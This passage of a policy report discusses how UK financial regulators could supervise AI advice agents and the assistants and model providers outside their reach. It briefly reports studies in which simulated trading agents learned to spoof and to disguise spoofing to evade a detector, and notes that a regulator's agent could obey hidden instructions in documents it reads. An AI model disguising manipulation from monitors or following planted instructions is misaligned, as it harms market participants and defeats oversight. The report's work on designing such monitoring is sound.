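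Approval also takes time. If the agents drafted 300 requests a day and five supervisors each had two hours to read them, the supervisors could spend only two minutes on each request. The FCA would then have the same problem as firms with overloaded reviewers. It could cap the number of drafts, or measure how often supervisors reject them. A very low rejection rate could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that supervisors are approving them without reading them.

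The model depends on timely, structured data about customers' outcomes. Mills identifies the "data and semantics layer", the shared definitions agents would use for terms such as "charge" and "complaint", as a key investment and recommends studying it closely first. He leaves open whether machine-readable data must be in place everywhere first or whether the FCA could connect its agents to firms case by case. Starting with a few large firms would be quicker, but the market-wide data would then omit small firms, which he expects to need simpler interfaces and more time. A supervisor could cover those firms with test clients and occasional samples.

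Mills also warns that closer monitoring could discourage innovation. If a firm installs a better agent whose recommendations differ sharply from the old one's, and the FCA's software sends the firm three queries in the first week, rivals may decide it is safer to keep their old agents. The FCA could reduce this effect by letting firms announce planned changes in advance and, when advice changes, by looking at the results before contacting the firm.

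### *The Agentic Regulator*

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a more technical design with four layers. In the first layer, software running beside each AI model checks its behaviour within milliseconds, can shut the model off, and keeps a log that cannot be altered. The second combines these signals across the firm so that compliance staff can spot several models failing together. The third, run by regulators, receives anonymised data from many firms and looks for collusion or growing concentration. Independent auditors run the fourth.

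In the worked case, the first layer could have blocked the purchase of Fund A because its charge figure was more than 90 days old. The second could have counted how many of the firm's clients were affected, and the third could have detected the same stale figure at thirty firms. The regulator would then have to ask the firms for names, since its data would be anonymous.

The paper illustrates the design with spoofing, drawing on earlier studies in which simulated trading agents learned to spoof. In one, an agent told only to maximise profit discovered the tactic once it could place and cancel orders. In another, a model learned to disguise spoofing as ordinary trading. The researchers then trained it against a second model that detected spoofing, and it had to trade without spoofing to avoid detection. Kurshan and colleagues suggest putting such a detector in the first layer and broader versions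 in the second and third.

The case study is only illustrative, although according to the abstract it "shows how the layered controls quarantine harmful behavior in real time". The earlier studies simulated the spoofing and some of the remedies, but nobody ran the four layers together or measured how much spoofing they would stop, how often they would raise false alarms or what they would cost.

Under the paper's design, regulators could send updates, such as a new limit on bias, that every firm's software would have to apply. A good update would protect clients at every firm within hours, but a mistake in an update would cause the same fault at all of them. The paper recommends diverse and redundant components, which would help if one component failed but not if all of them applied the same wrong instruction. Regulators could limit this risk by trying each update at a few firms first.

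### Comparing the three designs

| | Central store | Standard queries | Regulator's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Searches take minutes, but the data are at least a day old | Minutes if automated, weeks if staff prepare answers | Minutes to hours, including follow-up questions |
| Completeness | Every reporting firm, but only the fields in the format | Anything firms have kept, but only what the supervisor asks about | The most detail, but the questions may differ between firms |
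| Security | One large target | Records stay at firms, but answers can reveal individuals | No large store, but a hijacked agent could reach many firms |
| Main cost | Preparing and sending every record | Running the query service and checking answers | Secure connections to every firm, and staff to oversee the agents |
| Who can check the result | Any authorised analyst can repeat the search | The firm can, and the supervisor can test it with samples | Someone with the agent's full audit trail |

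For retail advice, combining a central store with queries to firms looks best. Firms would send the store a small set of facts without names, enough to calculate most of the market-wide indicators. They would keep the rest of their data and answer standard queries about it. The regulator's agents would choose from the permitted queries and read the answers, but would not explore firms' systems freely. A supervisor could then repeat any search or query, even if she could not reproduce the agent's reasons for choosing it.

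### What supervisors already run

Existing tools are much narrower than these designs. The SEC's MIDAS system collects share prices and quotes from public and private feeds but cannot follow an order from start to finish. The European Central Bank uses software to search supervisory documents and help review questionnaires about candidates for bank boards.

The FCA scans newly registered websites for signs of scams and searches for misleading financial promotions. After it intervened, authorised firms amended or withdrew 573 promotions in 2021 and 19,766 in 2024. The FCA attributes the increase partly to better digital tools. But the figures would also rise if the FCA hired more staff or firms published more bad promotions, and they do not show how many misleading promotions the tools missed.

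The Australian securities regulator, ASIC, published a more informative test. In early 2024 it used a language model, Llama 2, to summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry and had staff do the same. Assessors who did not know which summaries were which gave the human ones 81% and the AI ones 47%. Today's models are far better than Llama 2, so the AI score is out of date, but any supervisor could repeat the blind comparison before relying on a new tool.

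### Objections and replies

The first objection is that a regulator should not know so much about people who have done nothing wrong. Keeping names and conversations at firms partly answers this. The FCA could also record every search its staff and agents make, let an outside body inspect those records, and publish how often it asks for identifiable files. A client might still object that nobody asked for her consent, and she would lose a little privacy even if the store held only banded facts.

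Which design is cheapest depends on how often supervisors query the data. Suppose 500 firms give automated advice and each spends £20,000 a year keeping records in the standard format, a total of £10 million under any design. Suppose also that a central store costs another £5 million a year, and that without one, each query costs every firm £200 in staff time, or £100,000 in total. The store becomes cheaper once the supervisor sends more than 50 queries a year. If firms automated their answers and the cost fell to £20 each, the threshold would be 500. These amounts are assumptions, but they show why a central store suits a few indicators that the FCA would calculate every week.

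False alarms also cost more if the regulator queries firms than if it keeps a central store. With a central store, the supervisor can investigate an alarm without contacting anyone, and drop it if the cause was only a popular fund cutting its charge. With queries, the same false alarm might cost 500 firms £100,000. Agents also make it so easy for the regulator to ask questions that it may ask too many. An agent that put ten follow-up questions to each of the 500 firms every day would send 5,000 a day, so the FCA would need to limit how many its agents can ask.

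Firms may also tune their agents to whatever the regulator measures. If a firm knows that the regulator measures how concentrated recommendations are, it could have its agent spread clients equally over five nearly identical index funds instead of recommending one. The concentration index would fall from 1 to 0.2, although the clients would own the same shares as before. Firms need to know what the regulator expects of them, so keeping every indicator secret would be unfair. The FCA could publish the outcomes it wants, such as low charges for similar products, and keep the exact formulas and test clients secret. A supervisor can also apply a new formula to stored data on last year's advice, which firms can no longer change.

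The regulator's own AI will make mistakes. It might read a charge of 45, recorded in hundredths of a percentage point, as 45% and wrongly report a firm that charges 0.45% for overcharging. It might also accept a fluent but wrong answer from a firm's agent, or follow a hidden instruction in a document it reads. Mills expects the FCA's use of AI to meet the standards it sets for firms, which should mean an audit trail for every agent and regular tests on cases with known answers. The regulator's agents should also request the underlying records, since a reply from a firm's agent is only a statement about them. Before a supervisor acts on a finding, the firm should see the records behind it and have a chance to correct any mistakes. A firm shown the misread charge could quickly explain the error.

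## What can a regulator inspect when the agent or model lies outside the firms it supervises?

Most of the records discussed so far belong to FCA-authorised firms, which the FCA can order to hand them over. But the saver who needs her £20,000 for a house deposit might ask a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, where to put it. The company that runs the assistant holds the conversation, and it may not be authorised by the FCA. Even a regulated firm may lack some of the evidence if a customer's own agent gave the instructions or if the firm rents its model from another company.

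| Case | Who holds the evidence | How a UK regulator could get it |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer asks a general-purpose assistant for advice | The provider has the conversation, the model version and the instructions; the consumer may have a copy of the conversation | From the consumer, or by investigating suspected unauthorised business |
| A consumer's own agent deals with a regulated firm | The firm has the orders; the agent's operator has the consumer's instructions and the agent's log | From the firm; from the operator if it is authorised or under investigation |
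| A regulated firm's agent runs on an outside model | The firm has its own log; the model provider has a second copy of the messages and a history of changes | From the firm, through its contract, or by demanding documents from the provider |

### Where the FCA's authority stops

UK law regulates activities, whatever kind of company carries them out. Mills explains that a company needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity for a specified product "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury sets this boundary, and the FCA can recommend changes.

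An assistant could cross the regulatory boundary during a conversation. Saying that people often keep a house deposit in cash is general information, but saying that Fund A is a good buy may be regulated advice, even if the assistant knows nothing about the saver. The test for unauthorised companies covers opinions on the merits of buying a particular investment. For most authorised firms, only a personal recommendation counts. If the assistant then places the order, its provider may also be arranging a deal. But recommending an ordinary savings account isn't a regulated activity, so an assistant could send thousands of people to a poor account without its provider needing permission.

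In a real case, a provider could argue that a free assistant doesn't give investment advice by way of business. An exclusion for overseas firms can also cover advice that a company with no UK base gives to someone who approached it first. The provider's position would be weaker if an investment platform paid it £50 for every saver it sent to Fund A. Mills warns that paid placement and referral deals could become established before oversight adapts.

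Doing regulated business without permission is an offence that carries up to two years in prison. If circumstances suggest that a company is doing this, the FCA can appoint investigators, who can require anyone with relevant information to answer questions and produce documents. Without grounds for suspicion, the FCA has no routine power to read the conversations of an unauthorised company's assistant. At an authorised firm, it can read 1,000 files just to find out how many contain unsuitable advice.

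### When a consumer asks an assistant for advice

In April 2026 Mills's researchers surveyed 5,026 UK consumers with a bank or savings account. About 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed.

Fewer people use these tools for their finances than trust them. Of the 92% who had done at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or investing, 16% had used AI to help. That is about 15% of everyone surveyed, compared with the 9% or so who take traditional advice. The two figures measure different things, because asking an assistant to explain a pension charge is very different from taking advice. The survey ran online, which may have raised the share of AI users.

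Only 40% knew they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose assistant's financial advice went wrong. The rest didn't know or believed they had some protection. If a regulated firm had told the saver to put her deposit into a share fund, she could have complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. After the same advice from an unregulated assistant, she might have a claim under consumer law, but Mills cites the Law Commission's finding that how well that law works can depend on the context.

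The platform that sold her the fund would have little evidence of what happened. Its file would show that she chose Fund A herself and bought £20,000 of it without advice. If 5,000 other people followed the same recommendation that month, the FCA would see 5,000 decisions that looked independent. Platforms could ask buyers whether an AI tool had suggested the purchase. Some people would answer carelessly, but if the share saying yes for one fund jumped from 5% to 30%, that would still be worth investigating.

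The saver is the easiest source of evidence. She can keep a copy of the conversation, and data protection law lets her request the personal data the provider holds about her. The provider must normally reply within a month. The reply should include her messages but might not include the model version or the provider's instructions to the model, which an inspector would need to judge whether other savers received the same advice. Without the provider's cooperation, the inspector could only run test clients through the public app and infer the pattern of advice from the answers.

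### The FCA's statement of November 2026

On 24 November the FCA set out what it expects of companies that build or use financial agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator's main concern is agents that go beyond providing information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The FCA told technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation. Activities that may require authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice, according to the FCA.

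The FCA also acknowledged that personal context makes the legal questions harder (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). Suppose the saver mentioned her house deposit three weeks ago and the assistant stored this in its memory. If she asks about funds today, an answer that looks general might be a recommendation based on her circumstances. An inspector who saw only today's messages could miss this.

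Some products may need authorisation only after they change. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that bring it within the regulatory perimeter. A provider can add such functions quickly, so an investigator would want a dated history of what the product could do.

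The statement applies existing law and does not give the FCA a new right to inspect unauthorised providers. The FCA expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, and to support those disclaimers with safeguards. A good disclaimer might correct the widespread misunderstanding about redress, but it would not help anyone reconstruct a conversation.

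Other UK regulators have powers that could fill some of the gaps. The FCA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four will work together. On 16 November they also sent ministers a joint letter setting out what they expect of firms that launch such agents (DRCF, 2026).

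In the saver's case, the ICO could demand information about how the provider used her personal data. The CMA could investigate whether hidden payments had influenced the answer, and it can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for breaking consumer law. Neither regulator would normally judge whether Fund A suited her. Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking for direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which the CMA enforces.

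### When a consumer's own agent deals with a firm

The FCA expects regulated firms to prepare for AI agents that act for customers. As Albu reports, firms need a way to tell whether an agent is contacting them, to check its permissions and the customer's consent, and to help the customer if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a digital wallet it controls, and what liabilities would follow.

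An agent that logs in with a customer's password through an ordinary browser is hard to tell apart from the customer. Suppose a client tells his agent to invest up to £5,000, but it invests £7,800. The firm's log shows an order from the client, and the £5,000 limit is recorded only in his conversation with the agent, on another company's servers. If the agent had connected through separate access with a signed mandate stating the limit, the firm could have refused the order.

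Payment law gives banks a reason to want the mandate. When a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that he authorised it, and a record that somebody used his login may not be enough. A bank that cannot show what the agent was allowed to do could have to refund the extra £2,800, or argue over whether the client consented to everything by giving the agent his password.

In separate guidance for consumers, the FCA says customers can control an agent by approving each transaction or by letting it act within set limits, according to Business Quarter. Individual approvals could give the firm evidence of consent for every purchase. With limits, one permission might cover hundreds of purchases, so the firm would need a copy of that permission and of every later change.

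Whether the FCA can also inspect the agent's operator depends on what the operator does. A company that, as a business, gathers data from customers' bank accounts or initiates their payments normally needs to be authorised or registered, so the FCA can demand its records. But if the client runs an open-source agent on his own laptop, there is no separate operator, and he holds the only full log. If he deletes the log, the regulated firm's copy of the mandate may be the best evidence left.

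### When a firm rents its model

Regulators have the most power in this case, because the firm remains responsible whoever supplies the technology. Albu reports that the FCA expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and which controls they need in real time and under stress. A firm can produce its own prompts, replies and tests, but usually not the provider's internal test results or a full list of changes to the model. If unsuitable advice rose from 2% to 5% after an update, the provider's records could show whether it had noticed a problem before releasing the update.

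The firm's contract with its supplier may give the regulator some access. When a UK firm outsources a critical or important function, FCA rules require that the firm, its auditors and the FCA have effective access to the relevant data and the supplier's premises. Under the EU's more detailed Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions must let the firm and its supervisor inspect the supplier, audit it and copy relevant documents.

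These rights are weaker when the firm buys an advice product from a software company that itself rents the model, because the firm has no contract with the model provider. Separate audits would also be wasteful. If each audit costs £40,000, thirty firms would spend £1.2 million examining the same model. A shared £150,000 audit would cost each firm £5,000.

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) recommends a voluntary scheme in which an independent assessor would certify AI providers against agreed standards. Regulators could accept the certificate as evidence of basic checks, though each firm would stay responsible for how it used the model. A certificate could confirm that the provider keeps a history of changes, but not what the model told a particular client on a particular day.

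The FCA can also obtain documents without relying on the contract. If it can require a firm to produce a document that somebody else holds, it can require the holder to produce it. A model provider in London could therefore have to hand over its copy of the messages behind the Fund A purchase, if it had not deleted them.

### The critical third parties regime

UK regulators can supervise a supplier directly once the Treasury has designated it a critical third party. The Treasury can do so if a failure or disruption in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then demand information, commission expert reviews and give the supplier directions.

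The regime's rules have been in force since January 2025, but a year later the Treasury Committee noted that the Treasury had not designated any providers. In its July plan, the UK government still described several large AI and cloud providers as outside direct regulatory oversight. It recommended assessing them and designating some where appropriate. The Treasury may have designated some since then.

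Designation would help most with outages and security breaches. A model that kept running but gave worse advice to cautious savers might harm thousands of people without threatening the financial system. Mills says the current powers are limited to systemic issues and recommends that the FCA consider asking the government to extend them.

### How the EU's powers compare

The EU has gone further in designating critical technology suppliers. In November 2025 its financial supervisors published their first list under DORA, which named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many firms use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through a large cloud service, so EU supervisors can inspect the cloud provider but do not have the same power over the developer. DORA also focuses on technology risk, and its inspectors would not assess the quality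 of investment advice.

The EU's AI Act covers the developers, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, but a national financial supervisor cannot use these powers itself. If a supervisor investigating a high-risk system can't get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant. This should help with credit scoring once the high-risk duties apply, but not with investment advice.

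Buza and Vaithyanathan also report that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act in August. Such services must assess the risks they create for society and pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor could examine how ChatGPT handles financial questions when reviewing its risks to consumers, but the audit would cover the whole service, so it would be unlikely to settle one saver's complaint.

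### When the evidence is abroad

Because UK firms depend on US models, much of the evidence may be outside the UK. The FCA can demand documents from a company's British office, but it may be unable to enforce an order against a foreign company with no UK base. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not compel KBR, a US company with no fixed place of business in the UK, to produce documents it held abroad. The FCA's powers come from a different Act, but a model provider could make a similar argument.

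The usual alternative is to ask a foreign regulator for help. More than 100 securities regulators have signed an IOSCO agreement to obtain evidence for one another. It works well for brokers' and banks' records of who bought what. An enhanced version from 2016 adds records from internet companies. However, it excludes the content of communications, which is what an inspector would need from an AI assistant.

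A separate agreement lets UK authorities order data directly from US technology companies, but only for serious crime, which it defines as offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. That includes fraud, but it wouldn't include unsuitable advice, which isn't a crime, or doing regulated business without permission, which carries a maximum of two years.

Mills recommends working more closely with IOSCO, the Financial Stability Board and foreign regulators, and a shared plan for AI incidents that affect many firms or authorities. For audit, the most useful addition would be an agreed way to ask a provider to preserve records. Otherwise the provider could delete its copies while a foreign regulator was still considering the request.

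### Should the perimeter move?

Mills recommended a review of general-purpose AI assistants outside the regulatory perimeter. It should finish within three to six months of his July report, so by early January 2027 at the latest. The UK government made a similar recommendation a week after his report, but neither has proposed a new perimeter.

Bringing assistants inside the regulatory perimeter would give consumers redress, give supervisors a routine right to see records, and treat similar services alike. According to the government plan, an unregulated assistant can give people saving and investment tips that their own bank cannot. If customers move to assistants for this reason, a growing share of advice will leave no record at a regulated firm, and the FCA's market-wide indicators will cover less of the market each year.

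The strongest objection is that providers might respond to regulation by refusing to answer. About 91% of consumers take no traditional advice, and for many of them the alternative to an assistant is no help. Suppose 1,000 such people ask an assistant about their savings. If 950 get good answers and gain £100 each, while 50 get bad answers and lose £1,000 each, the net gain is £45,000. If regulation cuts the share of bad answers from 5% to 2% but the provider serves only 700 people, the net gain rises to £54,600. If the provider serves only 500, the net gain falls to £39,000. The net gain equals the original £45,000 when the provider serves about 577 people.

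These figures are invented, and they leave out compliance costs and the redress that some of the losers would receive. But the review could measure how often assistants give harmful answers and how many people providers would stop serving, which are the two figures that matter most.

Industry opinion is divided. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, argued that regulators should not add regulation and guidance prematurely and should focus on points of genuine uncertainty. TheCityUK found demand for clarity about existing rules where unregulated technology providers are involved. Both groups represent regulated firms, which would benefit from stricter rules for their new competitors and lighter ones for themselves.

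Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. It could start with assistants that recommend particular investments to large numbers of UK users. Providers would have to record the model version and instructions, keep those conversations for six years unless the user asked for their deletion, and give users a copy on request. They would also have to answer the FCA's standard queries with counts. The extra cost should be modest because providers already store many conversations, so they would have less reason to stop answering investment questions.

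This would not give the saver access to the ombudsman, and it would not cover people who run open models at home. Full authorisation would still make sense for a provider whose agent moves money or that earns a commission on what it recommends, because the potential harm is greater and the provider has income to pay for redress. The government could also reduce the banks' disadvantage by easing the rules on them. Mills suggests that if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors, the FCA could reconsider whether targeted support should let regulated firms tailor their help to individuals.
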